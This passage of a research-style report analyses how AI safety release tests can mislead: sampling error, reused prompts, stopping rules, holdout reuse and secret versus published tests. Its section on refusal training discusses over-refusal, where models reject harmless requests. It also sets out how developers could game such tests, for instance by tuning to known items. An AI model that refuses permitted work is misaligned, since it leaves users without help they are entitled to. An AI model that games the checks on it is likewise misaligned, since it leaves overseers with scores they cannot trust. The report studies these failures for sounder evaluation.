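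Both intervals assume independent prompts, and test sets often break this assumption. A tester may write one scenario and reword it five ways, or translate each prompt into ten languages. A model that answers one version unsafely will probably answer the others unsafely too, so 500 prompts contain less information than they seem to. Miller's remedy, the clustered standard error, comes from the social sciences. The tester takes each prompt's score minus the average score and adds up these differences within each group, or cluster, to get a total *D* for that cluster. For a large test, the formula then amounts to

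$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

If the differences within a cluster are unrelated, they partly cancel in the total, and the result is close to the simple standard error. If they are all the same, the totals are larger, and the result is the same as counting each cluster as one prompt. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one.

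In the example, suppose the 500 prompts are 100 scenarios in five wordings each, and the model always treats the five alike. Unsafe answers now come in fives, so the model passes if it answers at most one scenario unsafely. With a true rate of 2 percent, the chance of a false pass rises from 6.5 to 40 percent. A safe model with a true rate of 0.5 percent also fails more often, 9 percent of the time instead of 4.

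The software package *evalci* (2026) lets testers apply these formulas directly to their results. Its documentation notes that, when answers are sampled at random, one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### Testing again on the same prompts

The 49 percent figure assumed fresh prompts for each checkpoint. Developers more often reuse the same set, and the effect of this depends on where the randomness lies. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

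$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + E[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The first part, Var(*x*), comes from the choice of prompts, since some are harder for the model than others. The second, E[*σ*ᵢ²], comes from the model, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. Only the second part makes scores differ when the same prompts are tested again.

A model might always answer the same 2 percent of requests unsafely and the rest safely. If the test happens to include only five of those unsafe requests, the model will pass every time the developer repeats it. Ten checkpoints that all share these weaknesses will pass or fail together, so the chance of at least one pass stays at 6.5 percent. At the other extreme, a model might have a 2 percent chance of answering any request unsafely. Reusing the same prompts then gives the same odds as drawing new ones, and the chance that at least one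 of ten checkpoints passes is 49 percent again. Reusing prompts therefore tends, by itself, to lower the chance that some checkpoint passes. But it also makes a false pass harder to detect, because repeating the test is likely to give the same result.

Real models lie between these extremes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. A grading model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 runs for 18 to 28 percent of prompts.

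Reusing the same prompts becomes more dangerous once developers learn from the results. A developer whose model gave 10 unsafe answers can read them, repair five, and pass. The true rate of unsafe answers falls if the repairs teach the model to refuse that kind of request, but stays close to 2 percent if the model learns to refuse only those five wordings. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires new prompts.

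### Choices that move a score near the line

The tester has to decide how to run and grade the test before any of this arithmetic applies. Each decision can be reasonable and still change the result by more than the five answers the example allows. Larsen's data show how large some of these changes can be, though the models are small and refuse only about 80 to 90 percent of the prompts. Results for a frontier model with an unsafe rate near 1 percent have less room to change.

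Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1 percent of the prompts according to one grading model and 79.3 percent according to another, a difference that would be 19 answers on 500 prompts. The definition of "unsafe" mattered more. Under the first grader, the model fully complied 5.9 percent of the time and gave partial help another 10.9 percent, so its unsafe rate is about 6 percent if only full compliance counts and about 17 percent if partial help also counts.

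The number of attempts per prompt can matter just as much. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of giving an unsafe answer to any prompt, and the tester samples five answers to each. If one unsafe answer is enough to fail a prompt, the model fails about 9.6 percent of prompts on average. If a majority of the five must be unsafe, it fails almost none. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 92.5 percent of the time, and recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures.

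Lowering the temperature makes results steadier, but it can change what the test measures. At temperature 0 a model takes the likeliest option at each step. A model that must answer in one word, and chooses the unsafe word 2 percent of the time at a higher temperature, would never choose it at temperature 0. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was lowest (3.0 percent) at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers had become less coherent.

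Larsen did not study exclusions, but the results by topic suggest how much they could matter. The 112 prompts about copyrighted material had a compliance rate of 45.9 percent, the highest of any topic. They made up 13 percent of the set and added almost 6 points to the overall compliance rate. A tester could sensibly argue that reciting song lyrics isn't a safety failure and leave these prompts out, which would make the model look much safer. There is less evidence on prompt format. Larsen compared different prompts rather than rewordings of the same one, and found that answers were somewhat less stable when a prompt ran to several sentences and somewhat more stable when it contained an obviously harmful word such as "bomb".

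The effect of a stopping rule can be calculated without an experiment. Suppose the tester checks the results after every 100 prompts, up to 500, and stops with a pass as soon as the unsafe share so far is 1 percent or less. A model with a true rate of 2 percent has a 40 percent chance of passing at the first check, by giving at most one unsafe answer in 100. Its chance of passing at any of the five checks is 46 percent, compared with 6.5 percent if the tester always runs all 500 prompts. A team that stops early to save money once the result looks clear has the same problem as one that stops early in order to pass.

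### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Adaptive analysis means using earlier results on a dataset to decide what to try on it next. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that if a developer designs all its models before seeing any results, the error of a test score shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test items. If the developer uses earlier scores to design each new model, the usual proof of this no longer holds, because the models depend on the particular test items.

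*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a holdout, a set of cases kept back for checking, can inflate measured accuracy. The researchers generated 20,000 artificial cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels assigned by chance, so no method could be expected to label new cases correctly more than half the time. They divided the cases equally into a training set and a holdout, selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both, and combined them into one predictor. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63 percent.

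Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. It compares a submitted model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout. If the scores are close, it tells the analyst only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it releases the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The analyst learns so little about individual holdout items that it becomes hard to fit a model to them. In the same experiment, the false accuracy disappeared when the analyst used Thresholdout.

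*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the version without a preset margin, the improvement must exceed about one standard error of the difference between the two models. In the example, suppose a checkpoint gives 10 unsafe answers, and its successor fixes six of them but gives four new ones. The reported score would stay at 10. If the successor instead fixed seven and gave three new ones, the reported score would change to 6.

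Blum and Hardt tested the rule by attacking it. They submitted random answer sheets, kept those that scored better than chance, and combined them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard the combined sheet appeared to beat chance by a wide margin, though it was no better than guessing on other data. The error from this attack grows at least as fast as √(*k*/*n*) after *k* submissions, while the Ladder's worst error grows only as (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). The Ladder is a large improvement for competitions with thousands of entries, but its error bound is of little help for a small safety test. With ten submissions and 500 prompts, the Ladder's expression is already about 0.17, or 17 percentage points, before any constant factor.

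A developer learns even less from a test that reports only "pass" or "fail". If the developer never sees the prompts or scores and stops at the first pass, every earlier result is "fail". The developer could have assumed those results in advance, so adapting to them gives no advantage beyond the number of tries. If all ten models submitted have true rates of at least 2 percent, the chance of a false pass is at most ten times 6.5 percent, or 65 percent, however the developer chooses them. The same reasoning underlies SparseValidate, another method by Dwork and colleagues, which answers only yes-or-no questions about the holdout. All of these methods require someone other than the developer to hold the test, because a company that runs its own test sees every prompt and answer.

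### Has reuse done much harm in practice?

Repeated testing on the same data has inflated scores less than theory led people to fear, at least in ordinary machine learning. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had tuned their models for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet. Recent models lost the least, and the order of the models hardly changed. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, recent models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

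A second study avoided the problem of building new test sets by using results from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Kaggle scores each entry on a public part of the test data during the contest and on a private part at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions and found little sign that entrants had fitted their models to the public part. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy. Recent studies of hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model trains, found similarly mild effects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no overtuning in about 60 percent of tuning runs. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Using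 the test set produced a real gain, but it was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed.

These findings are much less reassuring for a fixed cutoff, because most of them concern rankings. If every score is inflated by a similar amount, the best model still comes first, but too many models pass. With a cutoff of 75 percent on ImageNet, at least thirty of the models that Recht and colleagues tested would have passed on the old images and none on the new ones. Harder images caused the drop, but that doesn't change this result. An error of 1 percentage point is trivial in a contest where entries score 80 percent, but it is as large as the whole allowance in the 5-in-500 test.

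The size of the test set also matters. Several of the competitions where public and private scores differed most had very small test sets, one with only 90 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, while the test set in the example has 500.

Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a test often does little harm because people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. A cutoff gives developers a reason to respond to small improvements too. If a model gives 6 unsafe answers and the limit is 5, one fewer allows its release, even if that is weak evidence that the model has improved.

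Language models are large enough to memorise test items that appear in their training data, as *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out, so a model may learn a public test even if no one tunes it to that test. Developers also score language models on many criteria at once. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the test size needed to guard against the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. If each model can be best on some weighting of the criteria, far more submissions count as clear improvements, which weakens the Ladder's protection.

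Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of two existing models. They counted an entry as a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The attack produced a false winner in 95 percent of trials on average when the feedback included results by task for every entry that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, and in 49 percent when it included only new records on the overall average. Few developers would search this way by accident, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The closest evidence on ordinary tuning comes from Fregonara and colleagues, who fine-tuned small language models to recognise paraphrases. On image tasks, using the test set gained nothing in more than 40 percent of runs, mostly because tuning with and without it led to the same settings.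 On paraphrases, using the test set gained nothing in only 13 percent of runs, and for half of the models the average gain was slightly larger than the normal variation between runs.

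## Publishing thresholds and tests in advance

Developers can tailor a model to a test only as far as they know what the test contains, so evaluators must decide how much to publish in advance. They can publish any combination of the cutoff, the kind of task, the test items and the consequence of failing.

| Published in advance | What a developer can do with it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
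| Cutoff | Work out how many points it needs, and stop there | Whether a reported score passes, and whether the line moved after the result |
| Kind of task | Train for that kind of task and neglect others | Whether the test covers the harms that matter |
| Test items | Train on the answers, or repair only the failures on those items | Whether the questions and the grading are sound, by running the test themselves |
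| Consequence of failing | Judge what a pass is worth, and so how much to spend on one | Whether the developer did what it had promised |

xAI's December 2025 framework gave the cutoff, the kind of question and the consequence, but not the questions themselves. Outsiders could have objected if xAI had reported an answer rate of 6 percent and released the model anyway. They could not have recalculated the rate.

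Hiding only the cutoff can change where scores cluster without increasing genuine improvement. Suppose that in the basic cutoff model, with a pass still worth 16, developers know only that the cutoff is equally likely to lie anywhere from 75 to 85. Developers whose models have true scores between 73 and 81 then do best by adding four points, and those with models between 81 and 85 add just enough to reach 85. The cluster at 80 disappears, and a smaller one forms at 85. Four fifths of each gain still comes from gaming, and if true scores are evenly spread, the total genuine improvement is the same as with a published cutoff of 80.

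### Commitment, notice and comparison

Publishing a cutoff in advance makes it harder for a developer to change it unnoticed. If a company sets its limit at 1 percent unsafe answers and its model then gives 1.4 percent, the company can still raise the limit to 1.5 percent, but outsiders can see that it did. Publication also lets developers plan safeguards months before a model is finished. If several developers use the same published test and cutoff, customers and regulators can compare their results.

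Medical researchers have a well-developed form of this commitment, called preregistration. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, hospital stays and a dozen other outcomes, and one of them may look good by chance. The researchers therefore file their main outcome, sample size and method of analysis in a dated public registry before they see the data. They may still report other findings, but readers can tell which ones the researchers singled out afterwards.

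An AI developer could file a similar plan before a release test. Besides the cutoff, the plan would have to specify the grader, the definition of an unsafe answer, the temperature, the number of attempts per prompt, any exclusions, the number of checkpoints and when testing stops. Choices about how to run and grade a test can easily move a score across the cutoff.

The developer can keep its questions private and publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short string calculated from the question file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so an auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that the questions have not changed. Neither the hash nor the plan prevents a developer from running the test privately first and registering the plan only once it likes the result. Using an outside tester who receives the model after the plan is registered would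 make this harder.

### The game between evaluator and developer

The main argument against publication is that it encourages narrow preparation. A developer can focus its training on the kinds of task in a published test even if no test items leak into its training data. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

In the game there is a finite set of tasks, *F*. A model *θ* gets a score *f*(*θ*) on each task *f*, and each task has a weight *μ*(*f*), which is its share of what matters in real use. The evaluator acts for society and wants a high value of

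$$u_E(\theta) = \sum_{f \in F} \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

However, the evaluator knows of only some of the tasks. The developer may know of others, for example from its own private tests. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then chooses a model. Finally, the evaluator carries out its procedure and publishes the score, which is all the developer cares about.

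If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer picks the model that does best on those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set can guarantee the best outcome for society if the evaluator is unaware of some task. Their proof adds one missing task, makes it matter a great deal, and supposes that the model best at it is not among the best on the published tasks. The developer then has no reason to choose the model that is best for society. They prove only that such a case exists for every fixed set, not that every fixed set does harm. If the missing tasks need the same skills as the published ones, a fixed set may work well enough.

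### Drawing one hidden task

Truong and colleagues propose a single-sample mechanism, in which the evaluator keeps its set of tasks secret and, after the developer has chosen its model, scores the model on one task drawn at random from the set. A developer that doesn't know what is in the set will maximise its average score over all the tasks it thinks might come up, weighting each by how likely it seems, *π̃*(*f*).

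The developer may then work on tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. Suppose a company finds in its own tests that its model gives dangerous help when asked in Swahili. If the company believes the evaluator might test Swahili, it has a reason to fix the problem, even if the evaluator has no Swahili test. The mechanism works partly because developers overestimate what the evaluator knows.

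How well it works depends on how closely the developer's expectations match what matters to society. If *θ*ᴹ is the model the developer chooses, then

$$\max_{\theta} u_E(\theta) - u_E(\theta^M) \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde{\pi})$$

The left side is society's loss from not getting the best possible model. *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of task weights. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no task has weight in both.

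The proof starts from the fact that, under the developer's weights, *θ*ᴹ is at least as good as the model that would be best for society. Any loss to society must therefore come from the difference between the developer's weights and society's. Truong and colleagues bound the effect of this difference on each model's value by 2*B*·TV, so the total loss is at most 4*B*·TV.

Suppose that chat accounts for 50 percent of what matters, agents for 30 percent and languages other than English for 20 percent, but the developer expects a test that weights them at 60, 35 and 5 percent. The differences are 10, 5 and 15 points, so TV, which is half their sum, is 0.15. With scores from 0 to 1 and *B* equal to 1, society's loss is at most 0.6. This guarantee is weak. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the bound is uninformative once TV reaches 0.25. Comparing the two models task by task tightens the bound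 to 2*B*·TV, or 0.3 in this example.

### Leakage over repeated rounds

A score on a single task is very noisy. If the evaluator averages over *k* tasks instead, the variance of the score falls to about *σ*²/*k*, where *σ*² is the variance of a model's scores from task to task. But the developer sees which tasks came up, and over repeated rounds it learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues consider a developer that knows every task and begins with the right weights, then shifts them toward the tasks it has observed. After *t* rounds it has seen *m* = *kt* tasks, and society's loss is at most

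$$4B \cdot \frac{m}{m + |F|}$$

where |*F*| is the number of tasks in existence. With 400 tasks, this bound passes *B*, and so stops guaranteeing anything, once the developer has seen more than 133 tasks. That happens in round 134 if the evaluator uses one task per round, but in round 17 if it uses eight.

The evaluator can respond by correcting its own blind spots. In the model, it finds one blind spot in each round, with larger ones more likely to be found, and moves a share *ρ* of its testing toward nearby tasks. In practice, it might find blind spots through users' reports of failures or a review of which languages and skills its tests cover. At a correction rate of *ρ* = 0.1, the part of the bound that comes from the evaluator's original bias shrinks to about 35 percent of its initial value after ten rounds.

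Truong and colleagues conclude that continual correction can restore the developer's incentive in the long run. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because imprecise corrections introduce an error that disappears only if each correction spreads over all tasks and all tasks matter equally.

They also derive a rule of thumb for how many tasks to use in each round by minimising the sum of the score's variance and the loss from leakage. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 between task scores, the rule gives about two tasks per round. The rule treats a unit of variance as no worse than a unit of lost quality, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would probably want a much more precise score than two tasks can give.

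### The MMLU-Pro simulation

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues built a simulation from the answers of 48 AI test takers to 13,542 items in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted a statistical model that explains the answers in terms of eight underlying skills, and used a pool of 400 tasks. Four of the skills were hidden, and the simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that needed none of them. The simulated developer had a fixed total amount of ability to divide among all eight skills, so getting better at one meant getting worse at another.

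When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer spent its budget on the skills those tasks measured, and publishing more of the 90 tasks could not fix this. When the evaluator drew a hidden task, a developer that knew of most of the eight skills and had seen enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. A developer that knew of only a few skills did not, no matter how many samples it had seen.

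In a second simulation, of 200 rounds, society's loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its tasks, and using more tasks per round made it grow faster. With correction, the loss rose and then fell. The worst results came from using many tasks per round and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues consider normal for many public benchmarks. They note that HELM, a collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

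The task pool comes from real answers, but no company trained a model in response to a hidden test. The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the results show how large the effects could be under those assumptions, not whether real developers behave this way. The theory assumes that developers maximise their expected score and have definite beliefs about the test, but those beliefs are hard to measure. It also assumes that a higher score on a task is always a real improvement, so it leaves out gaming that improves only the score.

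The theory mainly concerns which tasks a developer works on when every extra point is worth the same, which is no longer true when there is a cutoff. Suppose the safety team again has ten months to divide between misuse in chat and misuse of agents, and the evaluator will test only one of them, chosen by coin toss after training. If reaching the cutoff takes eight months for either, a team that spends five months on each is certain to fail, while a team that spends eight months on chat passes half the time. The hidden draw then rewards the narrow preparation it is meant to prevent. If five months were enough to reach the cutoff, dividing the time evenly would guarantee a pass, and the hidden draw would work as intended.

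### When announcing the test works better

Economists have studied the same choice in schools and workplaces. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares a high-stakes exam to police enforcing a speed limit. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and the fine is 30. If they hide, the expected fine is 3 per mile of speeding, so a driver who gains 5 per mile from speeding will speed all the way. If the police announce where they are, that driver will slow down for those 10 miles. Hiding works better for a driver who gains only 2 per mile, because the expected fine exceeds the gain and the driver slows down for all 100 miles.

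Lazear concludes that schools should announce what is on the test when students find learning hard, and be vaguer with students who learn easily. By the same reasoning, if a safety test can cover only 10 of 100 kinds of misuse, keeping those ten secret works when guarding against each kind takes little effort relative to the expected penalty for neglecting it. When it takes a lot of effort, a secret test may achieve nothing, and announcing the ten would at least get developers to guard against those. The better choice could differ between a large developer and a small one facing the same test.

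In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea of making tests unpredictable to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they could not know which part the exam would cover. Bevan and Hood made a similar case in 2004 for English hospitals, which had been gaming a published list of performance indicators.

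Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks. In their version, the worker has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier for them. If the employer publishes how much it pays for each, the worker puts too much effort into the easier task. Even a menu of published pay schemes cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. The employer can instead prepare two schemes, each paying more for a different task, and choose between them at random after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will then balance the two tasks as insurance.

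The insurance motive is essential here, unlike in Truong and colleagues' game. A worker who doesn't mind risk responds to the average of the two schemes, so the employer gains nothing by hiding its choice. Workers who do mind risk want higher pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge or is too tolerant of risk, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. They also identify conditions under which secrecy is better, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task.

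AI developers clearly know better than any regulator which of their safeguards are easy to improve. Safety also tends to need balance, because strong protection in chat doesn't make up for weak protection in agents. It is harder to judge how much a company dislikes the risk of failing a release test, and a company racing a competitor may prefer a gamble to a certain delay.

### The dispute over bank stress tests

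Bank regulators have argued for years about how secret their tests should be. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates what large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the results to calculate how much extra capital they must hold. The recession scenario is roughly equivalent to the test items in an AI safety evaluation, and the statistical models that estimate losses from it are equivalent to the grader.

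Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse whether a regulator should reveal its stress-test models to banks. Banks can game the test if they know the models, but if the models are secret, they may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of doing badly on the test. The regulator can solve the problem of excess caution by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for instance if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little damage. In AI safety testing, the counterpart of this caution is over-refusal. A developer that can't tell how a hidden grader scores answers to borderline chemistry questions may train its model to refuse all such questions, including those from students.

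The Federal Reserve has disclosed more about its stress-test models over time. Until 2018 it described them only in broad terms, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it began publishing more detail on certain equations and showing how the models treated made-up loan portfolios, but it still did not reveal the models fully. In October 2025, a memo from its staff, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), asked the Board to publish the models for public comment.

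Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* quotes an explanation that one reason the Board had committed itself to more transparency was "an effort to avoid litigation". American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports another reason from Board member Stephen Miran, who argued that the test had been obscure from the start and had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure and public comment would bring.

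In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) published the final scenario for that year's test of 32 banks, with unemployment rising to 10 percent and house prices falling by about 30 percent. It also froze the banks' existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could correct any faults the public pointed out in the models. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board approved the new system by six votes to one on 30 September. The Board must now invite comment every year on the scenarios and any material changes to the models.

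The Board will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. It expects the changes together to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their total. Michael Barr voted against the changes. In TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, he warns that they will significantly weaken the test and leave regulators relying on one that lacks credibility. The 2027 test will be the first under the new rules, so it will be some time before there is evidence on whether banks exploit the published models.

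### Secret thresholds for suspicious payments

Banks keep some thresholds secret, which allows a more direct look at whether thresholds stay secret in practice. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Because that figure is public, criminals learned to split large sums into smaller deposits, a practice known as smurfing that Congress outlawed in 1986. Banks also set their own confidential thresholds, above which a payment triggers an alert for staff to review. If criminals knew these thresholds, payments should cluster just below them.

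Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for this pattern at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They studied two kinds of payment from 2019, one with about 50,000 transactions and the other with about 250,000, each with its own secret threshold. For each kind, they fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of payment sizes, leaving out those near the threshold, and used it to predict how many payments should fall there. Smurfing would produce more payments than predicted just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

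Jensen and colleagues found no sign of manipulation. Their estimates of the share of manipulated payments ranged from −3.22 to 0.12 percent, depending on the kind of payment and the range of sizes, and none was significantly above zero. The bank later stopped using one of the thresholds, which allowed a second check. Payment sizes in the month before the change did not differ significantly from those in the same period a year later. Comparisons over more than two months did show differences, which Jensen and colleagues attribute to the Covid-19 lockdown.

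To learn what the method could detect, they added smurfing to artificial data. When they split up 0.5 percent of payments, the method found the smurfing every time. At 0.1 percent, it missed the smurfing in the smaller dataset and found it in two of three analyses of the larger one. The method may perform worse on the real data. An estimate of −3.22 percent means the curve fitted poorly near the threshold, and an error of that size could hide the roughly 1 percent the method reported when they split up 0.5 percent of the smaller dataset's payments.

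The result is consistent with secrecy working, but it would look the same if Spar Nord had few money launderers among its clients, or if the launderers knew the threshold and stayed well below it. The study also doesn't compare Spar Nord with a similar bank whose thresholds were public. The closest parallel in AI testing is a hidden cutoff. A money launderer can make many small payments and watch what happens. A developer submits few models, but it usually learns whether each one passed and may also learn the score.

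### Practice sets, hidden sets and accountability

An evaluator can publish the kind of task it will use and keep the items secret. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, does this in AILuminate, a benchmark of how often chat models give unsafe answers. Developers can check their models on a practice set of prompts, and MLCommons grades the models on a hidden official set. Developers can therefore learn what MLCommons counts as unsafe but can't train on the exact prompts used for grading.

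If a model gives 1 percent unsafe answers on the practice set and 4 percent on an equally difficult official set, the developer has probably fitted the model to the practice prompts. A small difference between the two scores doesn't rule out unsafe behavior elsewhere, because both sets contain the same kinds of request. If neither set tests agents, for example, a model could do equally well on both and still give dangerous help as an agent.

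Rotating tests have a similar limitation. LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability, draws new questions from recent sources every month, so developers have little chance to memorise them. But if an evaluator replaces old chat questions with new chat questions, developers can still specialise in chat. To encourage broader preparation, the evaluator has to add new kinds of task, which takes much more work than writing new versions of old questions.

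Secrecy makes all of these arrangements harder to check. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce auditability and public accountability. If a hidden test contains ambiguous questions or a grader that counts apologies as refusals, a developer that fails unfairly can't show why, and the public can't tell when a model has passed by mistake. The Federal Reserve opened its models to comment partly to find such faults. An evaluator can restore some scrutiny by letting independent auditors see the hidden items, or by publishing the items after retiring them, though this shows developers what the evaluator tends to ask. For biological weapons, even retired questions may be too dangerous to publish, since a good test question can show an attacker which step matters.

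When a developer runs its own release test and keeps the questions confidential, the public can no longer check the result, but the developer can still prepare its model for those specific questions.

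## Experiments on training and fine-tuning toward a safety test

Researchers can directly test the effects of training toward a safety test by training a model this way and then measuring something the training did not target, such as its performance on held-out questions, its responses to harmless requests, or its behaviour after further training. An improvement in the test score alone counts as gaming.

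### Training a model to refuse

Companies often raise a model's score on a floor test by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This can cause over-refusal, in which the model rejects harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look like dangerous ones.

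Refusal training teaches a model to help or refuse depending on whether the request is acceptable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's switch to grading the model's answer instead. The new method penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as pointing the user to a safer alternative. A model trained this way can explain to a student how nerve agents affect the body without explaining how to make them.

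OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its older model o3. It reports safer answers to dual-use questions (those with both harmless and harmful applications), less severe failures and much more helpful answers. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence than the comparison with o3, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. All of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which uses the method. If the finding holds, any floor test that counts refusals is flawed, because it would mark many of GPT-5's partial answers as failures, and the score could fall while the model became safer.

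*ALTSTEER* (2026) also states that safety training centred on refusals can be "shallow and brittle", but its method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### A safety score that one constant answer can earn

A model can do well on some safety tests without being able to tell safe from unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, the model has to label 571 records of what an agent did as safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the unsafe records that it catches).

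A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is just the share of records that really are unsafe, *π*. Therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, which gives 1.054/1.527, or 0.690. Of the 21 models that produced valid answers, five scored below 0.690, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97 percent of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed many of the unsafe ones.

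The formula also shows that an F1 cutoff means little unless the share of unsafe records is known. If 80 percent of the records were unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe would score 0.889. It would pass a cutoff of 0.85, but it would fail the same cutoff on R-Judge. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives such a model 0.5 whatever the share of unsafe records.

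Wang and colleagues calculated the constant answer's score and did not train a model to give it, but Llama 3.1 8B came close, clearing only 4 percent of the harmless records. It also had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task it completes. Across all 18 models, though, the rank correlation between clearing harmless records and safety on AgentHarm was +0.02, so more suspicious models did not generally do better on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues had suspected a trade-off after their first seven models, where the correlation was −0.64. They also found that a quarter of all random groups of seven from the 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so anyone who compares a handful of models could easily find a drawback of safety training that doesn't exist.

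AgentHarm also has a weakness, because an agent earns credit for every part of a harmful task it leaves undone, whether it refused or failed. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by making it worse at all long tasks. Less capable models don't always score high, though. Mistral-Nemo, the weakest of the 18 models on a test of graduate-level science, scored only 0.35 out of 1.

After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and safety on a separate set of jailbreak prompts, with a wide interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation doesn't show that AgentHarm tracks safety in general. It was also calculated across different companies' models, so it cannot show how tuning one model toward AgentHarm would change that model's jailbreak score.

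### Removing dangerous knowledge

The honest way to lower a model's score on a ceiling test is to reduce the model's knowledge. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use further training to remove knowledge from a finished model, a method called unlearning.

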